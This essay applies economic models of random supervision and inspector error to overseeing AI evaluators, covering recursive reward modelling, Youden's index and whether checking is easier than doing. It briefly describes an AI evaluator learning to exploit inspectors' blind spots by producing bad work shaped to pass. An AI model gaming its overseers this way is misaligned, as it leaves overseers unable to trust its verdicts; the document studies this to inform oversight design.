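# Inspector competence as the hidden premise of random supervision results

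## The random supervision result and what an inspection reveals in it

Random supervision is a way of keeping people working when nobody has time to watch them all. A supervisor inspects each subordinate with a known probability, at unpredictable moments, and withholds pay from anyone found idle. Economists used the idea in the 1970s to settle whether a company must become less efficient as it adds layers of management. Under certain conditions it does not, because rare inspections can keep every layer working however many there are, and the owner needs to inspect only the few people directly below.

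The result is attractive to anyone who has to oversee many AI systems, because expert attention is scarce. Some proposals for making it go further amount to hierarchies, in which AI systems check other AI systems and human experts check some of the checkers. But the economic models assume that an inspection shows the truth about the work. That seems fair when a foreman looks to see whether somebody is at the bench, but it is a much bigger assumption when a human expert examines the work of a system that may be better at the job.

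### Control loss and the Calvo-Wellisz model

A manager can oversee only so many people, so a growing firm has to add layers. In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, Williamson (1967) assumed that each added layer loses a fixed share of what the firm's workers could produce, much as a message degrades when passed from person to person. Economists call this control loss. If each layer preserves 90 percent, six layers preserve about 53 percent, and eventually the loss from adding another layer outweighs the gain.

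Williamson took the size of the loss as given. Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, tried to derive it from the incentives of the people in the hierarchy. Mookherjee (2009) gives a compact version of their model in *Incentives in Hierarchies*.

Everyone below the owner is the same kind of person. Each chooses an effort *a* between 0 and 1, the fraction of the week spent working. People like pay and dislike effort, so an employee who earns *c* and works *a* has utility *u(c) − v(a)*, where *v* rises more and more steeply as *a* increases. A production worker who works *a* brings in revenue *P·a*. Supervisors only inspect, so they bring in no revenue directly.

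They divide their time equally among their subordinates. Suppose there are *Mᵢ* supervisors at level *i*, each working a fraction *aᵢ* of the week, and *Mᵢ₊₁* people at the level below. Then each subordinate gets *aᵢ·Mᵢ/Mᵢ₊₁* of supervisor time, and the probability of a successful inspection is

*p = g(aᵢ·Mᵢ/Mᵢ₊₁)*,

where *g* is a function that starts at zero and increases. With more subordinates per supervisor, *p* falls. If the supervisors stay at home, *p* is zero. With probability *p* the owner learns, from the supervisor's report, how much of the week the subordinate worked, and Calvo and Wellisz assume that supervisors report honestly.

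If a supervisor has observed that an employee worked a fraction *a* of the week, the employer pays *a·w*, where *w* is the wage for a full week. If nobody has observed anything, the employer gives the employee the benefit of the doubt and pays *w*. The punishment for shirking is therefore mild, because an employee who skipped two days loses only two days' pay, and only if there was an inspection.

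Given all this, the employee picks the *a* that maximises

*p·u(w·a) + (1 − p)·u(w) − v(a)*.

The middle term does not contain *a*, so an extra hour of work earns money only if there is an inspection. This is why effort rises with *p*. For example, if the employee values pay at its face value and effort costs *k·a²/2*, for some constant *k*, then the best choice is *a = p·w/k* (up to a full week). Halving the chance of inspection then halves effort, unless the employer doubles the wage. The employer also has to pay enough that people prefer the job to their alternatives.

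An owner with no supervisors inspects all *n* production workers herself. She has one unit of time, so *p = g(1/n)*. Each additional hire leaves her less time for each worker, and everybody works a little less. As *n* grows very large, effort falls towards zero but the wage bill does not, and the firm loses money. Such a firm therefore has a best size, with some number of workers *n\**, effort *a\**, wage *w\** and profit *π₁\**. So far, the model seems to support Williamson.

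### Why depth sets no limit

To grow further, the owner must hire supervisors. A supervisor is also an employee whose boss inspects at random, and chooses effort by the same formula as a production worker. The owner can therefore offer supervisors the same wage *w\** and the same probability of inspection *p*, and they will respond with the same effort *a\**. Since a supervisor works only a fraction *a\** of the week, he or she can give *a\*·n\** subordinates the attention that the owner gave to *n\**. Those subordinates face the same wage and the same *p*, so they also choose *a\**. The owner can keep adding layers in the same way.

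It remains to check that this makes money. When the firm adds a layer, the people who used to be at the bottom stop producing and start inspecting, which costs the firm their revenue. Below them come *Mₙ* new production workers, each with an expected wage of *W\**. Mookherjee works out the net change in profit, which comes to

*(Mₙ/n\*)·(π₁\* − P)*.

The change is positive whenever *π₁\** exceeds *P*, meaning that the owner earns more by supervising one layer of workers than by doing production work full-time on her own. The same condition ensures that *a\*·n\** is greater than one, because one-layer profit is *n\*·(P·a\* − W\*)*, which with a positive wage cannot exceed *P* unless *a\*·n\** exceeds one. Each layer is therefore larger than the layer above it, and both *Mₙ* and profit grow without bound as the number of layers increases.

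The owner has no more time than before and still inspects only *n\** people. Her inspections affect production workers only through a chain of supervisors. The workers work because a supervisor may inspect them, the supervisor inspects because someone above may find out if he doesn't, and so on up to the owner. If one supervisor stopped inspecting, *p* would fall to zero for his subordinates and the work below him would stop.

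The result depends on employees not knowing when they will be watched. Calvo and Wellisz also considered employees who know exactly when a supervisor is watching. These employees work only while watched, so getting half a week of work from one of them takes half a week of supervision. A hundred production workers who each work half a week then need fifty weeks of supervision. That takes a hundred supervisors who each work half a week, and they need a hundred supervisors of their own. Adding more layers doesn't reduce the fifty weeks of supervision needed from the owner at the top, who has only one week to give. She can keep only two production workers working half a week each, so in this version the size of the firm does have a limit.

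Mookherjee points out that even some scope for random audits removes the limit again. Once one supervisor can keep more than one subordinate at work, the copying argument applies as before. So in both versions, the limit depends on whether people can tell when an inspection is coming, rather than on depth itself.

### A worked example

*Incentives and Loss of Control in an Optimal Hierarchy* (Qian, 1994) presents a version with easier arithmetic. The employer requires a particular level of effort and pays nothing to anyone who turns out to have done less. Suppose effort is all or nothing, so a person either works the full week or does not work.

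Let the effort cost *v* = 1, measured in the same units as pay. Each supervisor has ten subordinates and inspects one of them, chosen at random, so *p* = 0.1. An employee who works gets *w* − 1 for certain. An employee who shirks keeps the wage nine times out of ten and loses it once, for an average of 0.9*w*. Working is at least as good as shirking when *w* − 1 ≥ 0.9*w*, which gives

*w ≥ v/p = 1/0.1 = 10*.

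The number of layers does not enter the calculation. The wage has to be at least 10 for a production worker, for that worker's supervisor, and for the supervisor's supervisor. It is the same in a firm with 1,000 production workers as in one with 1,000,000:

| | 1,000 production workers | 1,000,000 production workers |
|---|---|---|
| Layers of employees | 3 | 6 |
| Supervisors below the owner | 110 | 111,110 |
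| Lowest wage that deters shirking | 10 | 10 |
| Wage bill per production worker | 11.10 | 11.11 |
| People the owner inspects at a time | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

A thousandfold increase in size raises the cost per production worker by about one cent in eleven dollars. That cost never exceeds 11.12, no matter how many layers the owner adds, because each layer of supervisors is a tenth the size of the one it supervises. If a production worker brings in 12, the firm is profitable with any number of layers.

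The work costs the employee 1, but the employer pays 10 because inspections are so infrequent. With twenty subordinates per supervisor, *p* drops to 0.05 and the wage has to rise to 20. In this example, the owner pays the extra amount once per employee, and it does not compound from layer to layer.

Qian also studied a case in which firm size is limited. In this case, nobody can be induced to work quite the full week, and the firm's revenue depends on the efforts of all the layers multiplied together. If everyone works 90 percent of the week, ten layers of supervisors leave only 35 percent of the revenue, before counting any shortfall at the bottom. This brings back Williamson's cascade, but Mookherjee finds it unsatisfying as an explanation, and it is hard to disagree with him, because the multiplication is simply assumed in the production function. It is unclear why a supervisor's effort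 should affect revenue except through the effort of the people supervised, unless managers do other useful things that the model leaves out.

### The step where the truth comes in

Most discussion of these models has been about when inspections happen, who gets paid what, and whether the firm can grow. This section is about a smaller step, what an inspection reveals. In Mookherjee's statement of the model, the "true value" of the employee's effort becomes known with probability *p*. An inspection therefore has two possible results. Either the employer learns exactly what the employee did, or the employer learns nothing and pays in full. The model does not allow for a supervisor who inspects the work and misjudges it.

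The supervisor's ability doesn't appear in *p* either, which depends only on how much time the supervisors work each week and how many people they have to cover. One could perhaps represent a clumsy supervisor by a lower *g*, so that an hour of inspection succeeds less often. But this would only make the supervisor fail to reach a finding more often, and the findings would never be false. The effect would be the same as a shortage of time, and the employer could use the remedies already described, a higher wage or fewer subordinates per supervisor.

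This simplification is defensible for the case that Calvo and Wellisz had in mind. The supervisor observes the fraction of the week that somebody worked, and most people can tell whether a colleague is at work. In the model, a production worker who works *a* brings in *P·a*, so revenue from that worker depends only on effort. A supervisor who has established the effort doesn't also have to judge whether the work is correct, which would be a different task.

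Later economists relaxed several parts of the model but not this one. In Datta's *On Control Losses in Hierarchies* (1996), the firm cannot monitor supervisors' effort directly and has to judge them by the production of the workers under them. Mookherjee reports that the copying argument still holds there under plausible assumptions. Datta is more guarded, and writes that unlimited growth is fairly easy to obtain when supervisors can monitor effort and harder when their pay has to depend on the quality of shop-floor output. That is at least a hint that what is inspected matters. In 1999 work that Mookherjee also covers, Masatoshi Tsumagari let supervisors with overlapping territories cross-check one another's reports, and again found no limit on size under reasonable conditions.

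The assumption of honest reporting has had more attention. In Jean Tirole's 1986 model, which Mookherjee sets out at some length, a worker bribes the supervisor to keep quiet. The supervisor is still never mistaken, because his evidence either establishes the worker's true productivity with certainty or establishes nothing. He can suppress evidence but cannot fabricate it. Such collusion is a serious problem, and in one of Datta's examples it is enough to limit the firm to a finite size, but it concerns what supervisors choose to say when they already know the truth.

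### From supervisors to AI evaluators

An AI system can be the supervisor in such a hierarchy. An evaluator is an AI system that judges other outputs and whose verdicts are themselves open to inspection, such as a model that reads another model's code and passes or fails it. The amount of code AI now writes creates demand for evaluators. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes three quarters or more of their new code. It also quotes an OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, as saying that staff have little choice but to have a second copy of the company's Astra model read what the first has produced.

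Researchers use the term scalable oversight for the general problem of supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors at the supervised task. The term's emphasis has changed over time, as two definitions quoted by Bodkin and colleagues show. In 2016, Dario Amodei and co-authors were concerned with how to make good use of limited human oversight when training AI models, while in 2022 Samuel Bowman and co-authors were concerned with systems that might be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. Recent usage tends to follow Bowman. For example, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes the aim as reliable supervision of systems whose capabilities may exceed the evaluator's.

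The difference between these definitions matters for random supervision. If experts have too few hours, the Calvo-Wellisz result is useful because it shows how a little inspection at the top can discipline a great deal of work below. The shortage of time is a real problem, and Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human reviewers long before the output is beyond an expert's understanding. But if experts cannot tell good work from bad, the model does not show how the result would help, because it has no variable for that ability.

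The proposal that most resembles a firm is recursive reward modelling, which *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) put forward as a research direction. It builds on the simpler procedure of ordinary reward modelling, in which a person gives feedback on an AI agent's behaviour, a second model (the reward model) learns from this feedback to score behaviour as the person would, and the agent trains on the scores. This procedure breaks down when a person cannot evaluate the behaviour unaided, for example because it is too technical or its effects take years to appear.

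The recursive version starts with an agent, *A₁*, that a person can train without help. At every later step *k*, the person trains *Aₖ* with the previous agent, *Aₖ₋₁*, helping to evaluate outcomes. The help might be a summary, missing background, or the solution to a sub-problem the person has split off. In one example from Leike and colleagues, an agent runs experiments and writes a research paper. To evaluate the paper, the person relies on an evaluator, another agent trained to review whether the experiments were done properly and whether the text reports them accurately.

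Leike and colleagues themselves compare their approach to a company. Each manager only has to evaluate direct reports and adjust their salaries, with help from other teams, and so on up to the chief executive. Unlike the owner in the Calvo-Wellisz model, who sees only the layer directly below her, the human user is supposed to take part at every level. Even so, the user's share of the evaluation shrinks as the hierarchy grows, and the user relies more and more on what the agents report. Such a company can take on problems that no single person could solve or even evaluate, but only if every employee is very competent.

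One of their two main assumptions is that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. They allow that this can fail for yes-or-no questions, where judging the answer may be as hard as finding it, and suggest that asking for an explanation as well would restore the advantage. This exception is a difficulty here because an evaluator's pass-or-fail verdict is itself an answer to a yes-or-no question. They also leave open whether one agent's mistakes lead to larger mistakes in the next. If training can keep such errors within bounds, they argue, one can show step by step, as in mathematical induction, that the whole hierarchy is aligned with the user's intentions. Bodkin and colleagues find that such protocols have made progress in limited settings, but they find no documented case of a frontier laboratory using them in production.

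Suppose a laboratory used the arrangement in the worked example. A human expert inspects one in ten of an evaluator's verdicts at random, and the evaluator loses its reward when the expert finds the verdict careless. The figure of 10 for the necessary reward depends on inspected careless work always losing the reward and careful work never losing it. Both conditions hold when a supervisor can see whether a worker is at the bench, but an expert who examines the verdict of a more capable system may be unable to guarantee either. Random supervision of AI evaluators therefore raises the question of how the result changes when an inspection does not reveal the truth.

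## What it means for an inspector to be competent

An inspector is competent to the extent that her verdict depends on whether the work is good. Her false pass rate, β, is the share of bad work she accepts, and her false alarm rate, α, is the share of good work she rejects. Youden's index, *J = 1 − α − β*, combines these into one measure of competence. It is 1 for an inspector who never errs and 0 for one whose verdict carries no information. For example, *J* is 0 both for an inspector who passes everything (α = 0, β = 1) and for one who tosses a coin over each piece (α = β = 0.5).

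These rates depend on the work being inspected as well as on the inspector. The same person may judge French prose well and wiring badly, and may catch crude mistakes but miss subtle ones. A claim about competence therefore has to specify the kind of work, the standard it should meet, and the mixture of good and bad pieces the inspector is likely to see.

### Honesty, diligence, time and power

Competence is easy to confuse with other things an inspector needs, such as honesty, diligence, time and the power to impose consequences. Suppose a homeowner asks her brother to check an electrician's work before she pays the last instalment. He has no reason to lie to her, he spends a whole unhurried Saturday taking the covers off sockets, and she has promised to withhold the money if he objects. But he knows nothing about wiring, and he passes a circuit with no earth connection because the lights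 come on.

Economic models of hierarchy offer a remedy for a shortage of any of these four. The Calvo-Wellisz model addresses a shortage of time with fewer subordinates per supervisor, a shortage of diligence with random inspection of the supervisors themselves, and a shortage of power with pay that the employer can withhold.

Dishonesty is harder to deal with. In Jean Tirole's 1986 model, as Mookherjee describes it, a worker brings in revenue equal to his productivity plus his effort. Productivity is either high or low, and only the worker knows which. A highly productive worker could slack off and pass for an unproductive one, so the owner has to pay him a bonus to keep him working hard. A supervisor who can prove that productivity is high saves the owner this bonus, so the worker is willing to bribe the supervisor to suppress the proof.

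The owner's best response is to reward the supervisor for producing evidence and to weaken the worker's incentives, so that there is less reason for bribery. The cost to her depends on the supervisor's attitude to risk, because evidence turns up only some of the time and his reward is uncertain. If he is indifferent to risk, she loses nothing. If he cannot bear any risk, such rewards are useless and the firm ends up with low productivity.

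All of this works by giving the supervisor a reason to report what he knows. If the homeowner offered her brother a hundred pounds for every real fault, he would look harder and object to more things, but he would be no better at telling which of them were faults. An employer can hire a more competent inspector or train the one she has, but that depends on someone being able to do the job, which the models assume.

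Time is the hardest of the four to separate from competence, since people make fewer mistakes when they can take longer. One way to separate them is to imagine an inspector who wants to be right and has as many hours as she can use. Any mistakes she would still make are due to a lack of competence. This test is slightly imprecise, because with ten years she could retrain as an electrician, but it is clear enough for inspections that last an afternoon.

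### Effort and correctness

Supervisors in the Calvo-Wellisz model only have to check workers' effort, but in most jobs effort does not guarantee correct work. An accountant may work all week on a set of accounts and get them wrong, while another may copy last year's figures and happen to be right.

Effort can stand in for correctness when effort reliably produces correct work. *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (Ouchi, 1979) gives the example of a tin can factory whose managers understand the process perfectly. If every worker and machine does the prescribed thing, proper cans come out, and nobody has to look at them.

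A thorough-looking log is only weak evidence that an AI evaluator's verdict is right, because nobody understands how the logged activity leads to a correct verdict in the way that Ouchi's managers understand how cans are made. Judging the evaluator by its log is still tempting, because a laboratory can easily record which files a model opened, which tests it ran and how much it wrote before it passed a piece of code. A human expert can also use the log to rule out some obvious kinds of carelessness.

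Four more familiar inspections show how far effort and correctness can come apart.

A time clock records when somebody arrives and leaves. Almost anyone can read it correctly, so an inspector's error rates on attendance are close to zero. But the clock doesn't record the quality of the work or even effort, since a worker can clock in and fall asleep.

On a kitchen hygiene visit, the inspector measures the temperature of the fridge, looks for mouse droppings and watches whether the cooks wash their hands. She sees one day out of many and cannot see bacteria, so she will sometimes pass a dangerous kitchen and fail a safe one. Still, a restaurant trying to please her mostly has to keep the food cold and the mice out, which its customers want anyway. Staff can hide mouldy food before a visit only if they know she is coming, and unannounced visits prevent this.

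Suppose a publisher who reads no Korean must inspect a translation into Korean. He can confirm that the translator spent three months on it, count the chapters and notice a missing page. But he cannot tell whether the jokes work or whether a sentence means the opposite of the original, and on such questions his *J* is zero however long he looks. He could pay a second translator to read the text, but she would then be the real inspector, and he would be no better at judging her work than the first translator's.

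A long mathematical proof is difficult in another way. The referee may understand every step, and mathematicians largely agree on what makes a proof correct, but one bad step can invalidate the whole proof. Suppose the proof has 1,000 steps, she judges each correctly 99.9 percent of the time, and her mistakes are independent. She will then object to something in about 63 percent of flawless proofs (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). These false alarms need not do much harm, because an objection prompts her and the author to recheck the step, but nothing prompts them to recheck a step whose flaw she missed.

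On the same assumptions, she would miss a single flaw only once in a thousand proofs. That estimate is surely too optimistic, because the flaws that survive in a finished proof are in steps that looked right to its author, who was also an expert. Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem, published in 1879, was accepted for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the mistake.

### Three strengths of the premise

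"The inspector is competent" can have at least three meanings, and a result that holds under one may fail under another. To state these meanings exactly, let *q(x)* be the probability that the inspector passes a piece of work *x*.

In the strongest version of the premise, inspection is perfect and always reveals whether a piece is good or bad, so *q(x)* is 1 for every good piece and 0 for every bad one.

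A weaker reading is that inspection is noisy but unbiased. The inspector passes every good piece with probability 1 − α and every bad piece with a lower probability, β. She makes random errors, meaning that only the quality of a piece affects her chance of misjudging it. The inspected party therefore cannot foresee them.

The weakest reading, the robust version, is that inspection beats chance even on work shaped to please the inspector. Some bad work may get past her more easily than other bad work, so that her errors are partly predictable. But any bad work the inspected party could produce, however disguised, is less likely to pass than honest good work. In symbols, *q(x)* < 1 − α for every such bad *x*.

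As claims about all the work that a party could produce, each of these implies the next, so the robust version requires the least. But it is hard to get evidence for it. People normally estimate α and β from a sample of ordinary work, and these averages don't show whether the mistakes are spread evenly. Suppose an inspector rejects 10 percent of good work and passes 20 percent of bad work, so that *J* is 0.7, but she passes one rare type of bad work 95 percent of the time. A party who discovers this type and submits nothing else will pass more often than one who submits good work. Against that party, *J* is 1 − 0.1 − 0.95 = −0.05.

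The supervision models of Calvo and Wellisz and of Tirole assume the perfect version, except that an inspection may also turn up nothing. Other economic models of incentives often let the employer see only a measure that mixes effort with luck. Since the worker cannot influence the luck, this amounts to the unbiased version. The usual statistical models of crowdsourcing, in which a company pays many people online to label images or text, also amount to the unbiased version. Each labeller has a fixed error rate and errs independently of the others, so combining enough labels cancels the errors out. Companies that slip in questions with known answers to catch careless labellers rely on the perfect version for those questions.

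None of these models was built for an inspected party that searches for the inspector's blind spots. An AI evaluator trained on an expert's verdicts may search for them without anyone intending it, because training reinforces whatever passes inspection. A hierarchy of evaluators therefore needs the robust version.

### Whether checking is easier than doing

One reason to expect inspectors to be competent, even when checking work they could not do themselves, is that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the standard example. Given only the product of two thousand-digit primes, recovering the primes is practically impossible, but checking a proposed answer takes a split second. Cook suggests that the unreliability of generative AI may matter less where answers are much easier to check than to find.

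NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems have no quick method of solution, though nobody has proved it. Some everyday tasks are also easier to check than to do. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, mentions sudoku puzzles and a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to build although anyone can quickly see whether it works.

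Jan Leike's work on recursive reward modelling relied on the same idea, and he later made it one of five reasons for optimism in his December 2022 essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. The approach was to have AI systems do much of the research on aligning AI with human intentions. Leike argued that people would find it easier to evaluate such research than to produce it, and he described the principle as very general.

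The principle that evaluating something is easier than producing it has exceptions, some of which Leike discussed in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a recorded talk. Encrypting a message is easier than breaking the encryption, and writing one's signature is easier than telling whether a given scribble is genuine. An audience member pointed out that digital signatures work the other way round, since everyone can verify them but only the holder of a secret key can produce them. Leike thought the important question was whether the principle holds for the things one wants to supervise, and he claimed that it does for academic research, including alignment research.

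Sceptics rightly point out that the mathematical examples come from a class of problems that computer scientists define by how quickly solutions can be checked, so they cannot show that checking is quick in general. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but there is no general method for deciding whether somebody else's program will stop. Similarly, a customer may find it very hard to establish that a large piece of code from a contractor has no security holes. There are tools for proving this, but stating exactly what the code should do, in a language the tools accept, can take as much work as writing the code.

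The usual reply is that nobody has to accept work they cannot check, and that a customer can send back an obscure program and ask for a clearer one. This policy is sensible when good work can be made clear with reasonable effort. Under random supervision, however, an inspector who rejects everything she cannot follow has a low β but a high α. Evaluators that judged a hard case correctly then lose their reward along with the careless ones.

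John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks the disagreement runs deeper than the choice of examples. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he tries to identify his main difference from Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, who has defended the view that verification is easier than generation. Wentworth's best guess is that Christiano thinks solutions are generally easy to verify, in some sense. If they are, delegation is fundamentally workable, because a person can give a problem to someone more capable and check the result.

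Wentworth's counterexamples are the ordinary goods in his house. A buyer can check whether a chair works as a seat by sitting on it. It is much harder to find out whether the chemicals used to make it are harmful, and a manufacturer has little reason to spend money on qualities that buyers cannot see. People who delegate work therefore get the properties that are easy to check, and get the others only by chance. Wei's website has the same problem, since a visitor can see that the photographs load but not whether the company stores passwords safely.

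Leike's own example helps show where each side is right. In the talk he imagines a language model that writes an entire code base, with too many subtle bugs for people to find. If a second model points out a possible bug, a person can confirm it much more easily than she could have found it. That seems correct, and one serious bug is enough to show that the code is bad. But to pass the code she has to conclude that no serious bug remains, and for that she may have to go through all of it. Checking is easier than doing when a short and complete test can show that the work is good, as with sudoku. The case is much weaker when the work is large and has to be free of flaws.

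The quality of some work also becomes clear only later. Leike has called it an open question how much easier evaluation is than doing the work when there is no feedback from the real world, for instance whether judging code is still easier than writing it if one may not run it. Ouchi's example of work that managers cannot evaluate is a research laboratory, because ten, twenty or even fifty years may pass before anyone fully appreciates a discovery. This example is a difficulty for Leike, but the two views are partly compatible, since a reader can often judge today whether an experiment was run properly, even if its importance will take decades to emerge. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* adds that some parts of alignment research seem easier to evaluate than others.

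Even where checking is easier than doing, random supervision needs more than that. The principle compares two tasks for the same person. A chess player may well find it easier to judge a move than to come up with it, but that doesn't mean she can judge the moves of a far stronger player. Because checking is easier, an inspector can supervise somebody more capable than herself, but there may be a limit to how much more capable that person can be.

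### Bosses who know less than their subordinates

Organisations have long had to manage people whose work their managers do not understand. Ouchi's framework starts from the observation that a manager can measure only two things, what employees do and what results from it. Watching what they do helps only if the manager knows which behaviour leads to good results. This gives four cases, for which Ouchi supplies the examples:

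| | Managers understand the process | Managers do not understand the process |
|---|---|---|
| Managers can measure the output | Watch behaviour or measure output (the Apollo moon programme) | Measure output (a fashion boutique) |
| Managers cannot measure the output | Watch behaviour (a tin-can factory) | "Clan" control (a research laboratory) |

The boutique owner cannot say what makes somebody good at choosing dresses, so she cannot write rules for it. But she can see how much of each buyer's selection sells, how quickly, and how far the leftover dresses have to be marked down. Her ignorance does little harm because she can soon judge the choices by their sales.

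Competition can also make up for a manager's ignorance. Ouchi studied a company whose purchasing department bought about 100,000 different items a year from some 3,000 manufacturers, with only 22 employees. The warehouses that stored and shipped the items needed about 1,400 employees, including around 150 managers. The purchasers did not have to judge whether a supplier's methods were efficient, because they could compare prices from several suppliers, whereas the warehouse foremen had to watch people work. The purchasing manager could sample the delivered goods to check whether a supplier had kept to the contract, but this again required someone who could recognise an acceptable part.

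In the research laboratory, neither kind of measurement works. Ouchi observes that such organisations concentrate on choosing and shaping people. They recruit a select few who have absorbed the profession's values through long schooling, and they keep up its ceremonies, such as tough questioning in seminars and publication in academic journals. He calls this clan control. He also warns that a control system built on unreliable measurements is likely to reward a narrow range of harmful behaviour, which is a stronger objection to incompetent inspection than wasted time.

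Ouchi's *Markets, Bureaucracies, and Clans* (1980) reduces the choice of control system to how ambiguous performance is and how far people's goals diverge. Organisations can tolerate divergent goals if they can measure performance precisely, and ambiguous performance if everyone wants nearly the same thing. Eisenhardt's *Control* (1985) joins this framework to the economic theory of agency, which studies how one party can get another to act on its behalf, and tests the combined framework in retailing.

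Random supervision is designed for people whose goals diverge, so it suits settings where someone can measure performance. If a human expert cannot assess an AI evaluator's verdicts, clan control is the better fit under Ouchi's framework, which would presumably mean relying on the evaluator's training to have given it the right aims. But a large part of the reason for inspecting the evaluator is that its aims are in doubt.

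Professional services raise the same difficulty outside the firm. In *Professional as agent*, Sharma (1997) examines firms that hire outside specialists for knowledge-intensive tasks and give them limited authority to make decisions. He argues that these relationships differ in kind from the one between an owner and a manager, on which agency theory had concentrated. In the standard theory, the employer usually cannot see what the agent does, but a client could watch her lawyer work all day and still not know whether the advice was good.

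*Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the idea of credence qualities, which a buyer cannot evaluate in normal use, and economists have studied markets for goods with such qualities ever since. One of the paper's examples is the claimed benefit of having one's appendix removed. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) places these credence goods alongside Phillip Nelson's two older categories, search goods and experience goods. Buyers can judge a search good before they buy it and an experience good once they have used it, but they may be unable to judge a credence good even after using it.

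*The Economics of Credence Goods* explains why, and includes software among its examples. The buyer can usually see how well things turned out but not whether she got what she needed. If a mechanic replaces a gearbox and the car runs well, the driver doesn't know whether a cheaper repair would have worked. Sometimes she can't even tell whether the gearbox is new. The mechanic who made the diagnosis can act on it honestly or use it to defraud her.

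If an evaluator passes some code and nothing goes wrong for a year, the review may have been excellent, or the code may have been fine to begin with. A good outcome is therefore weak evidence that the review was careful, although a bad outcome can reveal that it was careless.

Managers do not generally know less than the people they manage. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, models a firm in which people nearer the top know more. Learning takes resources, and so does finding the right person to solve a given problem. It is therefore most efficient for production workers to learn to solve the most common or easiest problems and pass the rest up to specialised problem solvers.

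Garicano's hierarchy is meant to solve problems rather than catch shirkers, but it would also make inspection easier, because hard cases go to someone better able to judge them. Many plans for overseeing AI likewise send hard cases up to a human expert, but the expert is less able to judge them when the AI evaluators are better at the task.

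## How much random error by the inspector the result can bear

If an inspector's errors are random, the people below her still have a reason to work as long as *J* is positive, meaning that bad work fails inspection more often than good work. Her errors weaken that reason, so the employer must compensate with higher pay or more frequent inspections. These errors add little to the cost if she is usually right, but can make the arrangement unprofitable if she is barely more accurate than a coin toss.

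### The incentive condition with an imperfect inspector

In Qian's example, a person either works the full week, with disutility *v*, or does nothing. Assume for now that effort always produces good work and shirking always produces bad work. The person is inspected with probability *p* and loses *F* if they fail.

Somebody who works loses *F* with probability *p·α*, because the inspector rejects a share *α* of good work. Somebody who shirks loses it with probability *p·(1 − β)*, because she passes a share *β* of bad work. Working therefore reduces the expected loss by

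*p·(1 − β)·F − p·α·F = p·F·(1 − α − β) = p·F·J*.

Working pays if this saving is at least as large as the cost of the effort:

*p·F·J ≥ v*.

The penalty in Qian's example is the loss of the wage *w*, so the wage must be at least *v/(pJ)*. With *v* = 1 and *p* = 0.1, a perfect inspector requires a wage of 10, as before. If she misjudges 20 percent of good work and 20 percent of bad work, *J* is 0.6 and the wage rises to 16.7. If she misjudges 45 percent of each, *J* is 0.1 and the wage is 100. When *J* is zero, workers and shirkers run the same risk of losing their pay, so no wage is high enough. When *J* is negative, workers fail more often than shirkers, and a higher wage makes shirking more attractive.

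The incentive depends on *p* times *J*, so an inspector can trade speed for accuracy. If she takes twice as long over each piece, she examines half as many, which strengthens the incentive only if *J* more than doubles. An inspector with a *J* of 0.2 might manage that, but if her *J* is already above 0.5, halving her pace weakens the incentive because *J* never exceeds 1.

### Wrongful acquittals and wrongful convictions

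Economists who study law enforcement arrived at the same condition. In the model of Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, a person would gain *g* from an offence, the authorities investigate with probability *p*, and the fine is *f*. They wrongly acquit a guilty person with probability *ε*ₐ and wrongly convict an innocent one with probability *ε*꜀. For example, police may stop drivers at random and give them a blood-alcohol test that sometimes reads too low or too high. A person who cares only about average gains and losses commits the offence if

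*g > (1 − ε*ₐ *− ε*꜀*)·p·f*.

The expression in brackets is *J*. Wrongful acquittals weaken deterrence by lowering the expected penalty for crime, and wrongful convictions weaken it just as much by reducing the benefit of obeying the law. Polinsky and Shavell credit the point about wrongful convictions to a 1986 paper by the economist Ivan Png.

A higher fine can offset both errors, but only up to the offender's total wealth. Beyond that limit, the authorities would have to investigate more often to offset them, and it is unclear whether they should, because errors also reduce what each investigation achieves. An employer faces a similar limit if the most she can take from a shirker is the wage.

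Higher penalties also have a drawback when people dislike risk. Most people obey the law, so a large fine exposes many innocent people to a small chance of a large loss. Polinsky and Shavell note that this can be a reason for much lower fines. Errors can also lead people to take too much care. If a court measures someone's precautions imprecisely and compares them with a legal standard, that person may take more precautions than are worthwhile, to be safe. An evaluator might similarly run far more tests than a piece of code needs.

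Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, tested whether the two errors do equal damage. In Milan, 192 undergraduates decided whether to take 10 euros from an anonymous partner. Thieves kept the money but paid a 10-euro fine if the check caught them, so theft brought no net gain when the check was perfect. In one version with errors, thieves escaped the fine half the time. In another, honest students had to pay it half the time, and in a third, each error occurred a quarter of the time. *J* was 0.5 in all three versions, and stealing left a student 5 euros better off on average than not stealing.

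In the first study, 48 students faced all of these situations. With a perfect check, 29 percent stole. This rose to 81 percent with wrongful acquittals, 87 percent with wrongful convictions and 77 percent with both errors. In the second study, 144 other students each made a single decision, and the gap between the two types of error was wider: 75 percent stole under wrongful acquittals and 92 percent under wrongful convictions.

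Risk aversion could explain the difference. Each student started with 10 euros. Under wrongful acquittals, an honest student kept 10 for certain and a thief ended up with 10 or 20. Under wrongful convictions, a thief ended up with 10 for certain and an honest student with 0 or 10. Stealing was never the worse choice in either case. But under wrongful acquittals it offered a chance to gain 10 euros, while under wrongful convictions it removed the risk of losing 10, which matters more to most people.

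To check this, Rizzolli and Stanca changed the starting amounts so that the stakes were reversed. Of the students who started with nothing and faced wrongful acquittals, 94 percent stole, compared with 78 percent of those who started with 20 euros and faced wrongful convictions. The amounts at stake therefore explained the difference, and the type of error had no detectable effect of its own.

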